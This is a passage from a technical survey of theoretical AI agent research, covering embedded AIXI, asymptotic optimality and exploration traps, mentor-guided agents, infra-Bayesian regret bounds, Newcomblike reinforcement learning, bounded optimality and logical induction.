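Fallenstein and other researchers at MIRI found such a class in 2015 by using *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than one half?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. A program could ask this about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, so any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. When the probability equals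 the threshold in the question, the oracle may give either answer. A version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can consider environments that contain agents like itself.

Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct approach, which they call *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program generated both. They prove that its predictor can fail even in an environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct next reward does not converge to 1. Ordinary AIXI's predictor learns this environment from any sequence of actions.

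The difference arises because ordinary AIXI gives an environment more weight only for predicting percepts well, while joint AIXI can also give a hypothesis more weight for predicting the agent's actions well, even if it is wrong about rewards. The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen by an adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. They show that the predictor learns every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the agent takes, if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 at each step. They leave open how well joint AIXI itself behaves. They consider the version with reflective oracles an excellent approach, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

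In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine joint prediction with a class that contains the agent. Their agent has beliefs about *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. If the agent gives the true universe positive weight, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. They construct suitable classes with reflective oracles and, separately, with a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own universal mixture. The new oracle avoids an arbitrary feature of reflective oracles, which have to assign some output to programs that never finish. However, it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

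These agents use a form of EDT, because they treat their own actions as evidence about which universe they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent that considers cooperating gives more weight to universes in which the copy also cooperates, so it can prefer to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this achieves much of what FDT aims for, and that the agent doesn't have to suppose its algorithm returns something it doesn't, because the agent is uncertain which algorithm it is running.

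Solomonoff's prior supports this kind of reasoning without any special assumption about copies. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the program twice, so the prior gives far more weight to a universe with two copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for every choice of reference machine, the prior links some policies and environments in this way arbitrarily strongly.

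Their construction restores the guarantee about prediction in worlds that contain similar agents, but only for idealized agents that share the same oracle. They expect any practical approximation will probably violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain. Their agents are also still vulnerable to dogmatic beliefs. For any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make exactly that policy the agent's best response. This problem may be worse than it is for AIXI. AIXI can believe that departing from its policy would cause a disaster, but an embedded agent can also treat the departure as evidence that it has been in a bad universe all along.

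## Learning agents, exploration and traps

Since AIXI's behaviour can depend almost entirely on its prior, its optimality is hard to defend without defending the prior too. One way to avoid arguing over priors is to ask whether an agent eventually learns to act well in every environment of some class, whatever it believed at first.

### Four criteria for a learning agent

Suppose an agent with policy π has been acting for a while, and its history before step *t* is *h*ₜ. Let *V*\*(*h*ₜ) be the highest value that any policy could still obtain from that point on, and *V*π(*h*ₜ) the value that π will obtain. Value still means expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The gap is

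*g*ₜ = *V*\*(*h*ₜ) − *V*π(*h*ₜ).

An *asymptotically optimal* agent closes this gap in the long run. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined strong and weak forms of this property. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) compared them with optimality in mean and with regret.

| Criterion | Requirement in every environment of the class |
|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | *g*ₜ → 0 with probability 1 |
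| Asymptotic optimality in mean | E[*g*ₜ] → 0 |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₜ)/*t* → 0 with probability 1 |
| Sublinear regret | *R*ₘ/*m* → 0 |

The regret over the first *m* steps, *R*ₘ, is the highest expected total reward that any policy could collect in those steps, minus the expected total that π collects.

The strong form implies both the weak form and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. The weak form allows infinitely many bad mistakes if they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Optimality in mean allows infinitely many if their probability goes to zero. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another never pays, and an agent plays the bad machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses only 10 in its first 1,000 steps, and it has sublinear regret and satisfies the weak form. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is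 at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so the agent isn't optimal in mean.

### Two doors

Regret compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning, while asymptotic optimality compares it with the best policy from its current position. The two comparisons can give different results when the environment contains a trap. In an example that Leike takes from Hutter, an agent must go through door *a* or door *b* and can never come back. In one environment, door *a* leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and door *b* leads to a reward of 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped.

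If the agent chooses door *a* with probability *p*, its expected regret per step is 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. An agent that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of 500 over 1,000 steps in either environment. Learning can't help, because the agent has nothing to learn from before it chooses. So no agent can achieve sublinear regret in every computable environment.

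Yet every one of these agents is asymptotically optimal in both environments, even in the strong sense. Once an agent has gone through a door, no action makes any difference, so the gap is 0 even if the agent receives nothing forever. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this consequence and think it is probably unavoidable when learning in environments with traps.

### What learning agents can achieve

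An agent has to keep exploring to close the gap, since something it tried long ago may have become worthwhile. How long each exploration must last depends on the *effective horizon*, the number of future steps that carry nearly all the discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy has the strong form over all computable environments. They assume a computable discount function and use two actions, up and down:

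1. In the first environment, up always pays 1/2 and down always pays 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing down for long stretches. So after some step *T*, it never plays down for an unbroken block that covers a quarter of the discount weight ahead.
2. The second environment behaves in the same way, except that once the agent has played down for such a block after step *T*, down pays 1 forever.
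3. The policy never plays such a block, so it never discovers the difference and its value stays at or below 1/2. Playing down from now on would be worth at least 3/4, so the gap is at least 1/4 forever.

Leike stresses that this result covers only policies that don't randomize. To see why randomizing helps, suppose that two downs in a row are enough to unlock the reward, and that the agent plays down at step *t* with probability 1/√*t*. This probability falls to 1% by step 10,000 and keeps falling, so the expected loss from exploring at each step approaches zero. But the probability of two downs in a row is about 1/*t*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent will play two in a row infinitely often.

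*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal. Inq explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain. Exploring at a rate that declines on a fixed schedule isn't enough in general, because some environments reveal important facts less and less often. The proof requires a bounded effective horizon, and the result probably fails if the horizon grows without limit.

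AIXI lacks even the weak form. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI has it, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved this for every agent that maximizes expected reward under a fixed prior over all computable environments. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment in which a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. If the agent explores at step *t*, it then gets zero reward for so long that its value falls to at most 1/*t*.

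Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in this environment. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimate when it explores would have to approach 0. But it never gives the true environment less than its prior weight *w*, and in that environment it could obtain 1/2 by sticking to the familiar action. Its estimate therefore can't fall below *w*/2, let alone approach 0, so AIXI must stop exploring at some point. In an environment that is identical up to that point but later offers a reward of 1 for exploring, AIXI stays 1/2 short of the best value forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

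Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp fixes this by adding phases of pure exploration. Whenever it expects to gain more than a certain amount of information, it spends one effective horizon learning as much as it can. The total information to gain is finite, so these phases become rarer. BayesExp achieves the weak form if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, each exploration phase lasts a fixed fraction of the agent's age, and no deterministic policy achieves even the weak form.

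Thompson sampling is an older method, devised for slot-machine problems. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. If the rewards fall short of what the drawn environment predicts, the agent lowers that environment's probability. The true environment keeps a positive probability, so the agent keeps returning to the best policy for that environment. Leike proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean over any countable class of environments that contains the true one. It lacks the strong form of optimality, because an agent that draws a bad environment follows a bad policy for many steps.

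All this exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose the first of 101 slot machines always pays 0.99. One of the other 100 always pays 1, but the agent doesn't know which, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 steps, an agent that always plays the first machine earns 1 less than it would have earned on the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, so it earns about 50 less. It will overtake the agent that never explores eventually, but not within 100 steps.

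No computable deterministic policy has even the weak form. An environment can run a copy of the policy and give a reward of 0 for the action the policy would take and 1 for any other, so the gap is always 1. This is much like Fallenstein's evil problem, except that here the environment penalizes the policy at every step.

### Exploration that destroys the agent

An asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps, and it has to explore them in case they contain something valuable. Leike credits Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves this as a general theorem.

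They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. They call an event *accessible infinitely often* if a recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following some computable policy for *k* steps would cause the event with probability at least ε, where *k* and ε are fixed. Under this assumption, they prove that if an agent has the strong form of asymptotic optimality, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. For the weak form, they prove the same about events whose opportunities recur for a positive share of the time.

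The proof for the strong form runs as follows:

1. Suppose that, from some recurring situation, the agent tries a certain policy exactly *n* times and then never again.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the next try, and then pays the maximum reward forever. It is computable, and nothing the agent has observed rules it out.
3. In that environment, the agent passes up a value of 1 again and again while obtaining less, so the gap never closes. This contradicts the strong form. The agent must therefore try every such policy infinitely often.
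4. If each try has at least a probability ε of causing an event, the probability that the event hasn't happened after *n* separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to 0.

If the event is the agent's destruction and ε is 1%, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries, and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can escape only if it loses every opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They defend the word by arguing that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would have lost much of its ordinary ability. But the theorem doesn't distinguish between an agent that loses its abilities and one whose surroundings somebody has made permanently safe. It also puts no limit on how long the destruction could take. The result is most worrying where there are many dangers and nobody is removing them.

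By contrast, an agent that maximizes expected reward can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from then on. The agent assigns prior probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 always gives 0, and 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) to each starting step *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9.

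At step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 already pays. Trying it once, and going back to action 0 if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will never pay is then 102/103, and another try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

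This is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent will never find out.

Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful. Orseau's theorem therefore seems to me weak evidence against AIXI, since a prudent agent in a dangerous world shouldn't want the property AIXI lacks. But this defence works only if the agent's fears are sensible. An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior also stops exploring, and neither form of asymptotic optimality distinguishes its groundless caution from the child's good judgement.

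### Mentors and recoverable environments

One proposal is to have a mentor, such as a human, do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues define an agent called Mentee that either acts on its own beliefs or hands control to the mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control goes to 0, and that in the limit Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that the effective horizon is bounded and that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy.

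Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, and it gave the mentor control in about 7% of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps.

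This guarantee is much weaker than asymptotic optimality, because a mediocre mentor sets a low standard. It also makes only exploration safe, so Mentee could still generalize badly from what it has seen and enter a trap while pursuing reward. Other proposals include exploring in simulation and taking only actions that the agent can probably undo.

Another option is to prove guarantees only for environments without permanent traps. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) considers *value-stable* environments, where the best value remains achievable after any finite sequence of actions. For any countable class of them, a single policy achieves the best possible value in every one.

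Leike uses a related condition, *recoverability*. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy for *t* steps and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, as *t* grows, the agent's expected value after the switch approaches what it would have been if the agent had followed the best policy from the start. Leike proved that optimality in mean implies sublinear regret in such an environment, provided the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions.

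The condition is hard to meet if the horizon is fixed, because a robot that needs 50 steps to walk back from a wrong turn loses the same share of its future value no matter when it makes the mistake. If the horizon grows over time, the same 50 steps use up a smaller and smaller share, so the condition is easier to meet.

Neither condition holds in the two-door example. The main question is whether they hold in the environments where people will use the agents. Cohen and colleagues point out that an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often works almost as well with another kind. But an algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

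### Guarantees when no hypothesis is exactly right

All the positive results so far concern the limit, and the theorems about Bayesian learners also require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads a programme in which researchers try to relax both limitations. They judge agents by *regret bounds*, which cap how much an agent can lose in a given number of rounds, and look for bounds that hold when the agent can't describe its environment exactly.

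*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the grain-of-truth problem as one reason to want such bounds. The usual response to this problem is to assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best strategy in some fixed set, but these guarantees are hard to obtain, and often impossible, for anything more complicated than labelling examples.

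*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy, Alexander Appel and others have developed since 2020, allows a hypothesis to describe the environment only partly. For each action *x*, a hypothesis *h* specifies a convex set *h*(*x*) of probability distributions over outcomes. On each round the environment may use any distribution in the set, and an adversary may pick it after seeing everything so far. The value of an action is the expected reward it guarantees:

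*v*(*x*) = min E_P[reward], with the minimum over all *P* in *h*(*x*).

Let *V* be the highest guaranteed value of any action under the true hypothesis. The regret over *T* rounds is then

*R* = *T* × *V* − E[total reward].

The learner is therefore competing with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not which distributions the adversary will pick.

For example, suppose an agent's hypothesis is only that slot machine 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and machine 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The guaranteed expected payoffs are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent should play machine 2. If the actual probabilities are 0.7 for machine 1 and 0.4 for machine 2, the agent's ordinary regret is 0.3 per round, but its infra-Bayesian regret is zero because it still gets the guaranteed 0.4 on average.

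This lower benchmark makes the guarantees possible, but also weaker. However, several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret must do about as well as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees. If the learner also considers the hypothesis that machine 1 always pays with a probability of at least 0.6, and this is true, it must learn to obtain about 0.6 per round.

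Worst-case reasoning needs its own rule for learning from evidence. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent can bet on red or on black, and either bet also wins if the ball drawn is yellow. The bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning, since there may be no yellow balls. The bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance, so a worst-case reasoner plans to bet on black.

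It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, red has at least a 1/3 chance, but black may have no chance because there may be no black balls. The agent would abandon its plan, although it knew in advance that it might learn this. An infra-Bayesian agent instead keeps the yellow balls' contribution as a fixed amount attached to each distribution. Red still scores 1/3 and black still scores 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. Updateless theories are also meant to keep later choices consistent with the plan, but they use a single prior.

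Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent. In one experiment, two slot machines gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better machine could also cause a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, and chose the action with the highest expected reward in the worst case. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

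| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. Its caution greatly increased its regret in safe worlds. The better machine gives 0.4 more reward per play on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to playing the worse machine 99 times. Aryal and colleagues also concede that their agent's regret still grows linearly.

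### The bounds of 2025 and 2026

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced a learner whose infra-Bayesian regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds for a large class of repeated choices. Under this bound, 100 times as many rounds bring 10 times the total regret, so the regret per round falls to a tenth.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning in repeated episodes. For *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps each, they proved a bound of about *H*√(*S*³*AT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier bound was about *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3), which grows faster with the number of episodes. Their algorithm may be too slow to use in practice.

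In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time learner with a √*T* bound for a class of these problems. In their setting, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another. Each hypothesis gives, for each action, a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. A geometric condition excludes equations whose solutions barely touch the ball of outcomes. The learner keeps a region of outcomes that its experience supports, and chooses the action with the best guaranteed reward over that region. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges it.

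Their simpler version repeats each action for a block of *n* rounds. Only a few blocks, about log *n* of them, teach the learner something new, and each can cost up to *n*. The other blocks, about *T*/*n* of them, cost about √*n* each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret is about

*n* + *T*/√*n*,

which is of order *T*^(2/3) when *n* is *T*^(2/3). The improved version ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current region is strong enough, and the total becomes about λ + *T*/λ for an adjustable number λ. Setting λ to √*T* gives a bound of order √*T*. For a million rounds, and ignoring constant factors too, these formulas give 20,000 and 2,000. Kosoy and Pathak had proved the *T*^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √*T*.

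No learner can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandit problems, for which that lower bound was already known. Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. For instance, if the outcomes lie in a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is NP-hard.

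These bounds don't remove the difficulty with traps. In the bandit setting, a true hypothesis has to hold after every possible history, including one in which the agent chose the wrong door. Since every action then yields 0, a true hypothesis can't guarantee more than 0 for any action. An agent that goes through the wrong door therefore has no regret by this measure. In episodic learning, the agent starts over after each episode, so no mistake is permanent.

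### Environments that respond to the policy

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can also depend on the agent's policy, which is how Aryal and colleagues treat Newcomb's problem. For each policy, including randomized ones, their agent calculates the expected reward that the policy guarantees, and it chooses the policy with the highest guarantee. In their version, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p* and the predictor's accuracy is α, the average winnings are

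10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*).

The expected payoff increases with *p* whenever α is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing yields $9 on average and two-boxing $2, so the agent one-boxes. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. The experiment therefore tests the choice of whole policies. EDT also recommends one-boxing here.

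An agent that has to learn from rewards may end up two-boxing. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study *value-based* learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Their environments respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. In their example, other drivers cut in front of self-driving cars because the cars are known to be cautious. Driving more boldly on random days wouldn't reveal how much this reputation hurts the cars, because the other drivers don't know which days those are.

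Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner explores enough for its estimates to become accurate and settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action, given that the agent is following that policy. Philosophers have long debated whether rational choice requires a similar condition.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent one-boxes, and fills the opaque box with that probability. One-boxing pays 10*p* on average, and two-boxing pays 5 + 10*p*. Whatever the policy, two-boxing looks better by 5, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. But the average winnings of a policy are

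*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. The learner can therefore settle only on the worst policy, which pays 5, when it could have had 10. Its explorations mislead it. While it mostly one-boxes, an occasional two-boxing brings 15, so it two-boxes more often, and the predictor then fills the box less often.

The result depends on what the predictor tracks. If it predicted each action with a fixed accuracy and the agent couldn't randomize unpredictably, the agent would face an ordinary learning problem, and rewards would teach it to one-box whenever the predictor was accurate enough. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know its probabilities without knowing which action it will draw. The result also depends on how much the agent explores. A learner that stops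 exploring only has to satisfy a weaker condition, which every deterministic policy meets, so it could settle on one-boxing.

Some learners never settle on any policy. In a version of Death in Damascus studied by Bell and colleagues, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city with probability one half. A common type of learner takes the action it estimates to be best, except when it occasionally explores at random, so it never gives the two cities equal probability and its policy can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which learners that mix their actions more smoothly fail to converge. Some value-based learners, however, find the optimal policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their probabilities. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to respond only partly to an agent's policy, and suggest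 extending existing learners to detect and correct such failures.

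## Bounded reasoners: logical induction and decisions under limited computation

Most of the agents so far are penalized for their mistakes but not for the computation they use. A regret bound usually counts rounds of play and sets no limit on computation between rounds. AIXI needs unlimited computation, and modal UDT needs a halting oracle.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a sure 0.6 and an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under standard Bayesian decision theory, the agent should work out the digit and then choose. Probably no computer can do that, and the theory doesn't cover agents that can't. Most people would take the 0.6, because as far as they can tell the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

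### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard that accounts for the time an agent spends thinking. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which no physical agent can do because choosing takes time. A chess program could instead search until it finds the right move, but that might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could try to choose the best way to deliberate, but that choice also takes time and is often harder than choosing the action itself.

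Their standard, *bounded optimality*, therefore ranks programs instead of actions. If *M* is a machine and **E** a set of environments with given probabilities, the bounded-optimal program is the one that maximizes

*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

over all programs *l* that *M* can run, where *V* is the expected value of the results. For example, a machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Relatively few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules against a given population of grandmasters. Some program always meets the standard, even if nobody knows which.

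The best program for an agent depends on when it must act. Suppose the agent has three procedures for choosing an action. The table gives the expected value of running each one alone, for two known deadlines and for one that is equally likely to come at any time in the first 10 seconds.

| Procedure | Running time | Value if it finishes | Deadline at 6 s | Deadline at 8 s | Unknown deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
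| A | 2 s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B | 5 s | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 | **0.25** |
| C | 7 s | 0.7 | 0 | **0.7** | 0.21 |

An agent can also run several procedures in turn and use the best answer it has when time runs out. That gains nothing here, but it helped in a simulated mail sorter, where letters arrived at random intervals and neural networks read the addresses. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

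Since exact optimality depends on small details of the machine, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if, on a machine *k* times as fast, its worst-case results are at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. The same *k* must work for all sufficiently complex environments.

With this allowance, a single program can handle every deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. For a deadline of *t* seconds, the first deadline in this sequence that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*, and the sum of the sequence up to and including it is less than 4*t*. A machine four times as fast can therefore finish all these runs within *t* seconds.

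Oesterheld and colleagues object that bounded optimality moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who has to find the program, which is also a hard problem. The standard also takes the probabilities of the environments as given.

### Prices for unproved claims

An agent that can't finish a calculation still needs to judge how likely the possible results are, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every truth of arithmetic does. A statement can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

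Since at least 1950, philosophers and mathematicians have proposed features that a good reasoner about logic should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of them. No method can have all 17, because no computable method can both have logically consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of every true generalization as it sees more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to have only two of the features, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten others followed as theorems.

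The idea of exploitation comes from the *Dutch book* argument for ordinary probability theory, in which a bookmaker sells an incoherent reasoner a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In its original form, the argument condemns anyone who is missing a single logical fact that the bookmaker knows. Garrabrant and colleagues protect the reasoner only against bookmakers with limited computing power. Their definition has four parts:

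- The *deductive process* publishes more theorems every day. On day *n* it might publish everything that PA can prove in at most *n* characters.
- The *market* is the reasoner. On day *n* it sets a price P*ₙ*(φ) between $0 and $1 for each sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.
- A *trader* is a procedure that computes its orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. The orders can depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.
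- A trader *exploits* the market if its possible net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit. On each day, this counts every assignment of true and false that agrees, by simple Boolean logic, with the theorems published so far.

A market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it.

A trader can profit from claims that are never proved or disproved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5 for a portfolio that is worth at least $10 once "φ or ψ" is proved.

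AI systems can also give inconsistent probabilities that a trader could exploit. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists forecasts in which different components of a language-model agent estimated different outcomes of the same event. For the 2026 NBA Finals, one component gave one conference a 53% chance of winning, and a second component gave the other conference 53%. A trader who sold a $1 share in each conference at those prices would collect $1.06 and pay out $1, whichever won.

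### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Constructing one is difficult because traders' orders depend on prices, and prices must be set to account for those orders.

The construction begins with one trader. A rule raises the price of φ by the number of shares the trader buys at the current price, or lowers it by the number it sells, while keeping the price between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. For example, if a trader buys 0.6 − *p* shares at price *p*, and sells when this number is negative, the price settled on is 60 cents, at which it doesn't trade. In general, at a fixed point the trader can buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so it can't gain whatever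 turns out to be true. A program can search for approximate prices that limit the trader's gain on day *n* to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its total gain is at most $1.

The last step combines all efficient traders into one. One subroutine keeps each trader within a budget. Another adds the traders together, including more of them each day, so that the combined trader exploits the market if any member does. The market sets its prices so that the combined trader can't gain more than $1 in total, which means none of its members can exploit the market either.

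### Properties that follow from the criterion

The proofs follow a pattern. If the market lacked a property, someone could write an efficient trader that exploits it.

| Property of a logical inductor | Trader that would profit without it |
|---|---|
| The price of every sentence converges | Buys when the price is low, sells when it is high, and repeats |
| The price of every theorem converges to $1 | Buys a share every day after the proof appears |
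| If the theory can't refute a sentence, its price doesn't converge to $0 | Buys a share at 1/2 dollar, another at 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on, for at most $1 in total |
| The price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" on day *n* converges to 10 cents, if late digits are hard to predict | Buys whenever the price is well below 10 cents, or sells whenever it is well above |

A logical inductor can also assign high probabilities to the instances of a pattern long before the deductive process confirms them. Suppose a very slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but nobody can prove this in general. For each *n*, the sentence "on input *n*, the program returns 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write, but proving it may require running the program for far longer than *n* days. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* still converges to $1. Otherwise a trader could buy one share for less than 1 − ε,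 wait for the proof, and then buy another. It would gain at least ε each time and never have more than $1 at risk.

The continuity condition prevents paradoxes when sentences refer to the market's own prices. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy; if it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price converges to 80 cents, and no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on well enough to exploit the market. Without the continuity condition, traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, and no price would balance their orders.

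### What logical inductors don't provide

These theorems don't specify how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time of their algorithm as "abysmal", and its convergence bounds are uncomputable. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so one could price every falsehood at $1 for its first trillion days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires.

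A logical inductor doesn't choose which questions to think about or how to act, but it could supply beliefs to an agent that does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests this for agents that meet unfamiliar programs. A time-limited FairBot either finds a proof that its opponent cooperates or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor can give a probability that the opponent cooperates while the search continues.

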